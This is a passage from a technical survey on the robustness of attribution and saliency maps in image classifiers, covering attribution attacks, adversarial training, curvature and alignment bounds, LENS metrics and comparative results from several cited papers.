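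With a budget of ε = 0.03, an attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003. Together they lower it by 3, from 2 to −1, and the label changes. The gradient map doesn't change, because it consists of the weights, which are the same for every image. Completeness gives no protection here because the entries of the gradient map add up to zero, not to the class score.

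With a black baseline, IG gives each pixel an attribution equal to its weight times its brightness. The attack changes each attribution by 0.0003, so the ℓ1 distance between the two maps is 3. This equals the change in the class score because every pixel's change moves the score in the same direction. If the attack instead changed each pixel by +0.03 or −0.03 at random, the ℓ1 distance would still be 3, but the class score would typically change by only about 0.03.

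Before the attack, the positive scores in the IG map add up to 26 and the negative ones to −24, leaving a class score of only 2. Changing the map by 6% of its total size is therefore enough to reverse the label. A typical score goes from 0.0050 to 0.0047, or from −0.0050 to −0.0053, which a viewer would hardly notice.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on attributions

Chen and colleagues turned the connection into a training objective, which adds a penalty for change in IG to the ordinary loss L:

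min over θ of E[ L(x) + λ · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of s( IG(x → x + δ) ) ]

This IG map explains the loss instead of the class score. Its path runs from the original image to the noisy one, so the map shows how much each pixel contributed to the change in loss. The function s measures the size of the map, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

If s adds up the scores and λ is 1, then by completeness the penalty is the largest value of L(x + δ) − L(x) within the budget. Adding the clean loss L(x) cancels the −L(x) and leaves the largest loss within the budget, which is the objective of adversarial training. For example, if the clean loss is 0.2 and the worst loss is 1.5, the penalty is 1.3 and the total is 1.5. The result holds for any path between x and x + δ.

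Adversarial training therefore already penalises change in IG, but only the net change. If noise gives one pixel a score of 5 and another a score of −5, the sum is zero and the penalty disappears. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this control over attributions can be weak. Summing the absolute values instead, which gives the ℓ1 norm, prevents the scores from cancelling.

With λ = 1, the clean loss plus the ℓ1 penalty is always at least as large as the worst loss, so making this sum small also protects the prediction. Because the maximum includes noise that changes the label, the gap left by attribution attacks doesn't arise. But the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. When Chen and colleagues trained with this penalty on MNIST, the clean loss ended at about 1 and the penalty at 10 to 20. That gives an upper bound of about 11 to 21 on the worst loss, while a network that gives all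 ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.3.

The penalty also differs slightly from what attribution attacks measure. An attack compares two attribution maps, each computed along a path from a black image, while the penalty uses one path between the original and noisy images. The difference between the two maps has the same total as the attributions along the single path when both explain the same function, but that total may be divided differently among the pixels.

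For a linear classifier with a standard loss such as that of logistic regression, the sum and the ℓ1 norm lead to the same objective. The worst noise moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so no attribution scores of opposite sign cancel in the sum. In both cases, training acts as though noise had lowered the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example with 10,000 pixels, this is 0.03 × 100 = 3. Training for stable IG maps is therefore equivalent to training for stable predictions in a linear classifier, but not in a network with hidden layers.

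### The curvature bound

The stability of a plain gradient map depends on input curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. The Hessian records this in a table of second derivatives, with one entry for every pair of pixels. Its largest eigenvalue in absolute size, written here as |ξ|max, is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes in any direction. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, give the bound

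‖∇F(x + δ) − ∇F(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ · |ξ|max

If the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4, moving the image by 0.1 changes the gradient by at most 0.4. This bound is approximate because it uses a first-order approximation of the gradient around the original image x. An exact bound would use the largest eigenvalue anywhere between the two images. The distances in the bound are ℓ2 distances, which become large when many pixels change slightly. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7.

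The approximation fails for ReLU networks. Their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, which would imply that the gradient doesn't change, yet the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input goes from −0.01 to 0.01. In softplus, the parameter β controls how sudden this rise is. With β = 10, the slope rises only from 0.475 to 0.525 over the same interval.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a related bound for softplus networks that fits attribution attacks especially well. All images with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short movement along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the score. The change in direction is at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. That curvature is at most the softplus parameter β times a constant that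 depends on the network's weights.

A smaller β therefore lowers the limit on how far an attacker can change the map. Dombrowski and colleagues used a smaller β in a copy of the network that only calculated maps, and left the classifier unchanged. The smoothed maps were substantially harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted them directly. Since every prediction stayed the same, attributional robustness can improve with no change in adversarial robustness.

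SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image, has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how fast the resulting map can change as the image changes, and doubling the standard deviation of the noise cuts that limit to a quarter.

### Why small gradients and low curvature differ

Low curvature keeps a gradient map stable, but it doesn't make a classifier hard to fool. Over a short distance r, the class score changes by at most about

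‖∇F(x)‖₂ · r + ½ · |ξ|max · r²

The first term depends on how steep the score is and the second on how quickly the steepness changes. Two functions of a single pixel x show the difference. The last two columns give the largest possible changes when x moves by 0.03.

| Class score | Steepest slope | Largest second derivative | Change in score | Change in gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
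| 0.001 · sin(100x) | 0.1 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

The first function's gradient is perfectly stable, but noise can easily change its score. The second has an almost constant score, but its gradient can go from 0.1 to nearly −0.1 within the step.

The Hessian's size is also misleading when gradients differ in scale. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten also divides their gradients and Hessians by ten. No predicted label changes, so the network is just as easy to fool, and its gradient maps look the same once they are rescaled for display. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient. This normalised curvature is zero for any linear classifier, however steep. Robust networks tend to have small gradients, so a smaller Hessian alone doesn't show that they are closer to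 linear.

In practice, the two properties often improve together. Srinivas and colleagues show that a later layer's curvature contributes more to the network's overall curvature when the earlier layers are steep. Steep early layers turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the later layer's input. Limiting the slopes can therefore lower the curvature too, and they suspect this happened in earlier work that penalised only gradients.

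The IG map depends on both properties. With a black baseline, a pixel's IG score is its brightness xᵢ times the average gradient along the path, Gᵢ. Noise therefore changes the score by

δᵢ · Gᵢ(x + δ) + xᵢ · ( Gᵢ(x + δ) − Gᵢ(x) )

The first term is large when the gradients are large, and the second is large when they change quickly. In the linear example, the second term is zero, and the first accounts for the whole ℓ1 change of 3. A stable IG map is therefore better evidence of a stable prediction than a stable gradient map is.

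### Alignment and the distance to the boundary

The completeness and curvature bounds do not explain why gradient maps of robust networks often resemble the object in the picture. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, relate this to the image's distance from the decision boundary. They define the alignment between an image and its gradient as

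α(x) = |⟨x, ∇F(x)⟩| / ‖∇F(x)‖₂

where ⟨x, ∇F(x)⟩ multiplies the image and the gradient pixel by pixel and adds up the results. Alignment is therefore the length of the image times the cosine of the angle between image and gradient, ignoring its sign.

For a linear classifier without a constant term, alignment equals the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. In the example with 10,000 pixels, the weights have length 1 and the score is 2, so the alignment and the distance are both 2. The image has a length of about 50, so the cosine of the angle between the image and the weights is about 0.04, and the gradient map looks nothing like the image. If the weights were proportional to the image, the alignment and the distance would both be about 50.

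Most neural networks also have biases, constants that the layers add to their results, and more than two classes. Etmann and colleagues therefore look at the predicted class's lead over its closest rival. They estimate the distance to the boundary by dividing this lead by the length of its gradient g, as if the lead kept falling at the same rate. In a ReLU network the lead equals ⟨x, g⟩ + b, where b collects the effects of the biases. It follows that

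estimated distance ≤ |⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖₂ + |b| / ‖g‖₂

The first term on the right is the alignment between the image and the gradient of the lead. A gradient map usually shows the gradient of the predicted class's own score instead, and switching to that gradient adds a second error term, which grows with the angle between the two gradients. Singh and colleagues summarise the theorem without the error terms, but an image far from the boundary is guaranteed to have a well-aligned gradient only when those terms are small.

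Etmann and colleagues tested the theory on networks made more robust by penalising large gradients, using 16 networks for MNIST and seven penalty strengths for ImageNet. They measured robustness as the ℓ2 size of the noise needed to change a label. On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off as the bias term grew.

For individual ImageNet photographs, however, alignment and estimated distance had no visible correlation, so a photograph's map doesn't indicate how much noise the photograph can withstand. The theory works better for comparing networks, since more robust networks tend to have better-aligned maps.

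A map can also align with the image without aligning with the object. A black pixel adds nothing to ⟨x, ∇F(x)⟩, even if the missing stroke there distinguishes a 3 from an 8. A bright background can raise the alignment more than a dark object does. Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, in *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations*, make this objection to training that pulls the map towards the image.

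### Does alignment make a map stable?

Singh and colleagues prove a link from alignment to stability. If the gradient is close to the image both before and after a small change, the two gradients must be close to each other:

max ‖∇F(x + δ) − ∇F(x)‖ ≤ 2 · max ‖∇F(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ε

where ε is the largest permitted length of the noise in the norm used. This requires the gradient to match the image in size as well as direction. For the linear classifier, the ℓ2 version gives a limit above 100, although the gradient doesn't change at all.

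The same reasoning works for directions alone, and Singh and colleagues' training method uses the angle. But the angles have to be small, because if each gradient is within 20 degrees of its image, the two gradients can still differ by slightly more than 40 degrees.

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) starts instead from the stability of the gradient map. If the map changes by at most λ per unit of distance and the nearest boundary point is a distance r away, the gradient at the image differs from the gradient at that point by at most λr. A stable map therefore shows roughly which pixel changes would take the image across the boundary, though those pixels may not lie on the object.

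On CIFAR-10, the average difference between the two gradients was 59.9 for an ordinary network and 1.23 for one adversarially trained against ℓ2 noise. The gradients were not rescaled to the same length before they were compared, so part of this drop may only reflect smaller gradients. On ImageNet, maps closer to the boundary's gradient tended to score better on two of four measures of how well a map picks out the object, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.46. The correlations for the other two measures were −0.19 and 0.07.

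### Why ℓ∞ training gives sparse maps

Adversarial training against ℓ∞ noise also tends to make gradient maps sparse. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel i, noise with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can raise the loss by about ε|gᵢ| through changes to that pixel and by about ε‖g‖₁ through changes to all pixels. Training on the worst-case noise is therefore roughly the same as adding ε‖g‖₁ to the clean loss. With an ℓ2 budget, the added term is ε‖g‖₂.

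Minimising the ℓ1 norm tends to produce gradients with many zeros. Suppose that two pixels carry similar information and that the classifier needs weights with w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm puts all the weight on the first pixel, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm uses both pixels, with w₁ = 0.61 and w₂ = 0.49.

Sparse weights can greatly improve robustness to ℓ∞ noise. Suppose the linear classifier uses only 100 of the 10,000 pixels, with weights of ±0.1, and still gives the image a score of 2. The weights still have an ℓ2 length of 1, so the alignment and the ℓ2 distance to the boundary are still 2. But noise of 0.03 can now move the score by only 0.3 instead of 3, which is too little to change the label. Both classifiers have perfectly stable gradient maps, but only the second map is sparse.

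Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend this reasoning to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. They let the number of training images and hidden units grow while the noise budget and the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrink at matching rates. The trained networks, or strictly a subsequence of them, then approach a classifier with the lowest possible average loss. When several classifiers share that lowest loss, training selects one that minimises

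average of ‖∇F(x)‖₁ over the data + α · complexity

The complexity term measures how large the weights must be to produce the function, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to noise budget. For a linear classifier, the expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. For a nonlinear classifier, the average can be small because the gradient is zero for many images and sparse for those near the boundary.

The theorem concerns a variant of adversarial training that penalises harmful changes in the network's output. This variant matches standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions, which do not include the usual cross-entropy loss. The proof also does not cover deeper networks, so the evidence for them is experimental. Lunk and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training. Even small perturbation budgets that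 kept clean accuracy close to that of ordinary training gave a much lower average ℓ1 norm and more gradient entries near zero.

Shrinking a gradient can push more of its entries below a fixed threshold without making it sparser. Lunk and colleagues therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which depends on the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm and does not change with overall scale. It is 0 for the linear classifier with 10,000 equal-sized weights and 0.91 for the one with 100. Hoyer sparsity rose with the ℓ∞ training budget, but neither ℓ2 adversarial training nor weight decay increased it. This supports the explanation based on the ℓ1 norm, because if robustness in general or smaller weights caused the sparsity, ℓ2 training or weight decay should have increased it too.

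Sparsity doesn't ensure that the remaining scores fall on the object. Gali and colleagues observed that networks trained with Chen and colleagues' method gave stable, sparse maps that were almost black, and ten people who saw examples all judged them poorly aligned with the object. Adversarially trained networks gave better-aligned maps, but attribution attacks could still change them. Gali and colleagues suspect that penalising change in the map pushes both the gradient and the curvature towards zero. Top-k intersection and Kendall's tau don't measure alignment with the object, because they only compare a network's map before the attack with its map afterwards.

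Gali and colleagues propose multiplying these measures by the map's similarity to a well-aligned reference map. They use an adversarially trained network's map as the reference, so that network gets a perfect alignment score by definition.

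## Does adversarial training make explanations harder to manipulate?

On most small image datasets, adversarial training makes attribution maps harder to manipulate, even though it only optimises label predictions. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is an exception, and the ImageNet comparison used random noise instead of an attack. The size of the benefit depends on how the maps are compared, and part of it may come from steadier class scores. Other changes to training, such as a larger learning rate, can also stabilise some kinds of map.

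### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks under attack

Singh and colleagues used Chen and colleagues' attack settings to attack the IG maps of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The datasets included GTSRB, which has small photographs of German traffic signs, and Flower, which has 17 kinds of flower.

| Dataset | Training | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
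|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 40.3% | 0.49 | 95.3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 69.0% | 0.72 | 87.3% | 44.1% |
| SVHN | ordinary | 60.4% | 0.57 | 95.7% | 0% |
| SVHN | adversarial | 39.7% | 0.56 | 92.8% | 50.1% |
| GTSRB | ordinary | 68.7% | 0.76 | 99.4% | 19.9% |
| GTSRB | adversarial | 86.1% | 0.88 | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Flower | ordinary | 38.2% | 0.56 | 93.9% | 0% |
| Flower | adversarial | 80.8% | 0.84 | 92.6% | 69.9% |

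On Flower, top-k intersection more than doubled while clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points, though the test set has only 136 images. The gain on CIFAR-10 came with an eight-point drop in clean accuracy.

On SVHN, adversarial training lowered top-k intersection by 21 points but hardly changed Kendall's tau. The attack replaced more of the highest-scored pixels in the adversarially trained network, but disturbed the order of all the pixels about as much as it did without adversarial training. Sparsity may explain this. If only 30 pixels have sizeable scores, the other 70 places in a top 100 go to pixels with scores close to zero, and a little noise can swap those for others. Repeating the attack with a smaller k would test this. The adversarially trained SVHN network also had higher accuracy under PGD than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, so robust predictions don't ensure a more stable map.

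In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath and colleagues also ran the top-k attack on IG maps. Adversarial training raised top-k intersection from 17.9% to 59.4% on Flower, from 38.4% to 74.4% on Fashion-MNIST and from 46.4% to 53.8% on MNIST. Both Flower figures are about 20 points lower than those Singh and colleagues reported, but the gain of 42 points is almost the same. The gains against the mass-centre attack were 27 points on Flower, 29 on Fashion-MNIST and 3 on MNIST. The paper has no table of these networks' clean accuracy.

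### When random noise looks like an attack

Kamath and colleagues argue that top-k intersection makes maps look more fragile than they are. For the ordinary Fashion-MNIST network, random noise of ±0.1 per pixel reduced the intersection to 53.8%, slightly below the 56.2% left by the deliberate mass-centre attack. For SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, only 31.3% of the top 1,000 pixels on ImageNet stayed in the top 1,000 after random noise was added.

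The reason is that top-k intersection gives no credit for a near miss. Kamath and colleagues therefore count a high-scored pixel as preserved if another one lies close to it. Let S be the k highest-scored pixels before the attack and T the k highest afterwards. N_w(S) contains every pixel within w rows and w columns of a pixel in S, so each pixel contributes a square of side 2w + 1. The two locality-sensitive measures, which they abbreviate to LENS, are

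LENS precision = |S ∩ N_w(T)| / k

LENS recall = |T ∩ N_w(S)| / k

Precision is the share of the old top pixels that have a new one nearby, and recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an old one nearby. With w = 0, both equal the ordinary intersection.

Suppose k is 4 and the top pixels are in row 2, at columns 2, 3, 4 and 8. After the attack, they are in row 3, at columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two sets share no pixels, so the top-k intersection is 0%. With w = 1, three of the four old pixels (those at columns 2, 3 and 4) have a new neighbour, so precision is 75%. All four new pixels have an old neighbour, so recall is 100%, even though no new pixel is near column 8.

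Kamath and colleagues adapt the rank correlations by replacing each pixel's score with the average over its square before ranking. This averaging can't increase the ℓ2 distance between two maps, so the curvature bound still applies.

### What changes under the new measure

The table shows the effect of the top-k attack on IG maps. The squares are three pixels wide for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and five for Flower.

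| Dataset and budget | Training | Top-k intersection | LENS recall | LENS precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | ordinary | 46.4% | 62.1% | 94.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | adversarial | 53.8% | 61.3% | 96.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 38.4% | 91.2% | 93.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | adversarial | 74.4% | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| Flower, 8/255 | ordinary | 17.9% | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Flower, 8/255 | adversarial | 59.4% | 84.4% | 91.7% |

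On Flower, adversarial training helps by at least 40 points on every measure. On Fashion-MNIST, its advantage shrinks from 36 points on one measure to fewer than five on another, because the attack mostly moved the ordinary network's top pixels to neighbouring positions. On MNIST, adversarial training has no advantage in recall.

The new measures can also be too lenient. If 100 top pixels were scattered at random over an MNIST image, about 70% of the image would lie within one pixel of them, so two unrelated maps could score about 70%, compared with about 13% for ordinary intersection. Real top pixels tend to cluster, which lowers the score expected by chance, but a LENS score still means little unless it is compared with that chance score.

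This problem is worse for another measure that Kamath and colleagues propose, which spreads out the top pixels. It picks the highest-scored pixel, rules out its neighbours, picks the highest that remains, and so on. For one Flower image, combining this rule with LENS raised the reported similarity from 14% to 95%. On ImageNet, the rule picks 1,000 pixels and assigns a 49-pixel square around each. These squares could cover up to 49,000 of the image's 51,529 pixels, in which case two unrelated maps would match almost everywhere.

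The attacks in the table were also designed to lower top-k intersection. When Kamath and colleagues redesigned the attack to lower LENS precision instead, it lowered LENS precision less than the original attack had. The LENS scores are therefore upper bounds on worst-case stability, and a better attack might lower them.

A survey offers some support for the criticism of top-k intersection. Participants saw a flower photograph with its original IG map and a map from a perturbed copy, without knowing which was which. For two images under the top-k attack, 70% and 81% of the counted answers "agreed" with the LENS measure, and for one with random noise 94% did. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 27 to 31 answers. Kamath and colleagues also counted it as agreement with LENS when participants answered that both maps explain the image well but are dissimilar, although these participants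 had noticed the change. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that perturbed maps still look plausible than evidence that they look the same.

### The missing attack on ImageNet

Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets. They base this on two ResNet50 networks for ImageNet, one ordinary and one adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255, and about 500 images with random noise. They tested six attribution methods: the simple gradient, IG, the gradient multiplied by the image, GradSHAP (which averages gradients between the image and random baselines), and DeepLIFT and LRP (which both pass the class score back through the network layer by layer). The LENS squares are seven pixels wide.

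| Attribution method | Top-k intersection: ordinary → adversarial | LENS recall: ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 38.3% → 17.3% | 78.8% → 72.5% |
| Gradient × image | 33.2% → 17.1% | 77.7% → 72.7% |
| IG | 26.4% → 19.5% | 71.5% → 73.4% |
| GradSHAP | 22.9% → 17.1% | 65.1% → 72.7% |
| DeepLIFT | 29.1% → 55.7% | 76.4% → 97.5% |
| LRP | 10.3% → 23.7% | 24.9% → 41.5% |

Adversarial training made four of the six maps less stable as measured by top-k intersection, but made four of the six more stable as measured by LENS recall. The IG results are especially hard to interpret, since 1,000 randomly scattered pixels would give a recall of just over 60%.

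Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack. On MNIST, adversarial training raised the top-k intersection of IG maps under attack but lowered it under random noise, from 73.8% to 68.7%. The decline on ImageNet could therefore be due to the use of random noise rather than the size of the dataset. However, adversarial training helped under random noise too on Fashion-MNIST and Flower, which is evidence against that explanation. Running the top-k attack on the same two ResNet50 networks would test it directly.

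### Steadier explanations or steadier outputs?

Another objection is that attribution attacks may partly measure changes in the class score, which they can alter as long as the label stays the same. Suppose that noise lowers a network's logit for "horse" from 12 to 4 while the next class stays at 3. The label is still "horse", but the network has much less evidence for it, and completeness requires the IG scores to add up to 8 less. Adversarial training might limit the fall to 1, which would require less change in the attribution map even if the attribution method is no better.

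Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue on these grounds that the usual tests mix attributional robustness with the classifier's own adversarial robustness. They propose comparing an image x only with images x̃ that the network treats as similar:

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖₂ ≤ ρ

where F_y is the logit of the predicted class. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness, is the average ℓ2 distance between the map of x and the maps of these images. To find them, they train a generative adversarial network for each test image. This is a pair of networks, one of which produces images while the other learns to tell them from the original. They consider random noise unsuitable because it often changes the label. In their example, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused about half of the images to be misclassified, and 0.06 raised this to 85%.

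The objection is sound, but the proposed method doesn't fully address it. Kiourti and colleagues use a high δ, so in practice the main limit on the output is that the label must not change, as in the older attacks. They also add a penalty to the generator's training that disappears only once the new image's logit is at least δ below the original's, which pushes the outputs apart. The measure uses unscaled distances between maps, so a network with smaller gradients gets a better score even if its maps change direction just as much. It is also an average, while an attacker needs only one image that works.

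Unstable outputs also can't account for all of the fragility of ordinary networks' explanations, since Dombrowski and colleagues replaced whole maps while hardly changing the outputs. It is still unclear how much of the benefit of adversarial training would remain if every attack had to leave the logits almost unchanged. Kiourti and colleagues' experiments don't address this, because they compare well-trained networks with ones trained for only an epoch or two.

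How much the objection matters depends on what the test is for. Choosing between attribution methods requires a measure that doesn't depend on the classifier's robustness. But if the concern is that an attacker will change a deployed classifier's explanations, the measure needs to include that robustness, because the attacker can exploit unstable outputs too.

### Smoothing the feature maps

The change in output also matters in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), which compares ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an added smoothing block. The block blurs each feature map, recombines the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the originals. Bhusal and colleagues place it after the first group of layers to remove rapid variations that would otherwise make the input gradient erratic.

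| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy under PGD | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under PGD | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Imagenette | Clean accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette | Accuracy under PGD | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |

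Adversarial training worked poorly on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It lowered clean accuracy by 25 points, and the resulting model had 12.2% accuracy under PGD with a budget of only 1/255.

Bhusal and colleagues tested the stability of the explanation maps by adding Gaussian noise to the images, without changing the prediction, and measuring the structural similarity of the maps before and after. They used 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly, so the networks were compared on the same images. Adversarial training made the maps more stable on all three datasets, and smoothing increased stability further, most clearly on Imagenette. Since the noise was random, the experiment doesn't show whether smoothing makes deliberate manipulation harder.

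A second measure, relative output stability, gave the opposite result for adversarial training. It compares the change in the map with the change in the logits, and lower values are better. For simple gradient maps, adversarial training raised it from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on Imagenette. With smoothing, the values were 11.77, 2.54 and 2.77. Bhusal and colleagues describe a trade-off in which explanations can fluctuate even when the logits hardly change.

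The ratio can get worse even when the map becomes more stable. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 0.6 and its logits by 2, a ratio of 0.3. If adversarial training cuts these changes to 0.3 and 0.5, the map changes half as much but the ratio rises to 0.6. Adversarial training is designed to keep the output steady, so we should expect some increase in the ratio. The benefit of smoothing is also small on CIFAR-10. For IG maps on that dataset, the paper gives the smoothed network's value as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, compared with 4.25 for the ordinary network.

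Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate simple gradient maps from 1 to 5, and the smoothed maps received the highest average ratings. For whether a map gave enough information, the averages were 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with smoothing. For trust in the classification, they were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. The students rated maps of unaltered images, so the ratings reflect how clear the maps look, not how well they resist an attack.

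### A larger learning rate

Adversarial training may not be necessary for stable gradient maps. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) obtained them by raising the learning rate, η, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. Large steps tend to overshoot narrow valleys in the loss, so training can settle only where the loss curves gently as the weights change. Earlier work shows that, for a simplified loss, the total curvature at a stable solution is at most 2/η. Raising η from 0.005 to 0.5 lowers this limit from 400 to 4.

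That curvature concerns changes to the network, while the stability of a gradient map depends on curvature with respect to the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two through a known inequality and several assumptions, including that training has nearly converged. Their argument compares upper limits on curvature, and reducing an upper limit doesn't guarantee lower curvature, so the case for larger learning rates depends mainly on the experiments.

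They measured sensitivity by scaling each map to length 1 and searching for the noise that moved it furthest. A value of 0 means the map kept its direction, and 0.61 means it turned by about 35 degrees. The table gives results for simple gradient maps from a ResNet50 and a vision transformer on Imagenette.

| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
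|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |

The larger learning rate gave about the same stability as the explicit penalty with roughly a quarter of the training computation. To keep the transformer's training stable, its final layer needed a learning rate ten times lower than the rest. Mehrpanah and colleagues also replaced ReLU with a smoother function in the ResNet50 after training. This cut its sensitivity to 0.00 but also cut its accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, so a sensitivity figure means little without the accuracy.

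The comparison with adversarial training is weak because it used a perturbation budget of only 0.0001 for the ResNet50 and 0.001 for the transformer. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the sensitivity of a ResNet18's maps more than the larger learning rate did. For simple gradient maps, adversarial training reduced sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.18, while the larger rate reduced it to 0.24. For IG maps, adversarial training reduced it from 0.11 to 0.07, while the larger rate raised it to 0.14.

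The ordinary ResNet50 may also have been a weak baseline. Its accuracy of 77% is far below the 96.3% that Bhusal and colleagues report for their ordinary Imagenette network, though the training procedures differ. Some of the improvement may come from correcting a learning rate that was too low. The attack on the maps used only ten steps, so a longer attack might change the maps more in all of these networks.

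### Why attention maps behave differently

Transformers offer another kind of explanation, based on attention weights, which determine how much each image patch draws on the others. Softmax usually makes these weights add up to 1. An attacker can't change the attention map if the layer can only spread its attention evenly, but may be able to if the layer can put all its weight on one patch, by moving that weight elsewhere. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the largest possible change to the map grows with the layer's ability to concentrate its attention. Larger learning rates make such concentration easier, so they can destabilise attention maps while stabilising gradient maps in the same network.

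On Imagenette, the larger learning rate left the sensitivity of the last layer's attention map at 0.14. It raised the sensitivity of the average over all layers from 0.03 to 0.11, and that of attention rollout, which traces attention through successive layers, from 0.12 to 0.35. Adversarial training lowered all three slightly, to 0.10, 0.02 and 0.10, but the resulting attention was almost perfectly even across patches, and a viewer can't tell from an even map where to look. On CIFAR-10, however, the larger learning rate lowered the sensitivity of the last layer's map from 0.91 to nearly zero.

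Mehrpanah and colleagues then removed the normalisation from the Imagenette transformer. With this change, the larger learning rate reduced the sensitivity of the last layer's map from 0.47 to 0.33 and of attention rollout from 0.29 to 0.17. It still raised the sensitivity of maps that combine attention with gradients, from 0.73 to 1.01. The benefit appeared with only one of the activation functions they tried, and a transformer modified this way can't reuse existing pretrained weights.

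## Does training for stable explanations also protect predictions?

Training a network to keep its attribution maps stable protects its predictions only in some cases. In the clearest test, networks trained for stable maps alone had almost no accuracy under PGD on four of five datasets. Other methods for stabilising maps raise accuracy under PGD, but most also train the network to classify noisy images correctly, so the protection may come from that part of the training.

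### Training for map stability alone

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, ran this test. Their method, adversarial attributional training or AAT, computes the classification loss L on clean images only and adds a penalty for change in the IG map:

min over θ of E[ L(x) + λ · max over ‖δ‖∞ < ε of (1 − r)/2 ]

Here r is the Pearson correlation between the maps of x and x + δ. The penalty is 0 if the maps are perfectly correlated and 0.5 if they are unrelated. A second version, AdvAAT, moves the classification loss inside the maximum, so the network also learns from images that noise has made harder to classify.

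The table gives averages over three runs. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Top-k intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 89.9% | 0.0% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 80.3% | 43.9% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | AAT | 73.7% | 0.4% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | AdvAAT | 72.2% | 24.9% | 90% |
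| GTSRB | ordinary | 98.5% | 14.7% | 39% |
| GTSRB | adversarial | 94.9% | 66.7% | 72% |
| GTSRB | AAT | 95.6% | 26.9% | 75% |
| GTSRB | AdvAAT | 91.7% | 65.9% | 84% |
| Restricted ImageNet | ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | adversarial | 80.0% | 68.2% | 81% |
| Restricted ImageNet | AAT | 88.4% | 0.02% | 91% |
| Restricted ImageNet | AdvAAT | 80.2% | 61.1% | 90% |

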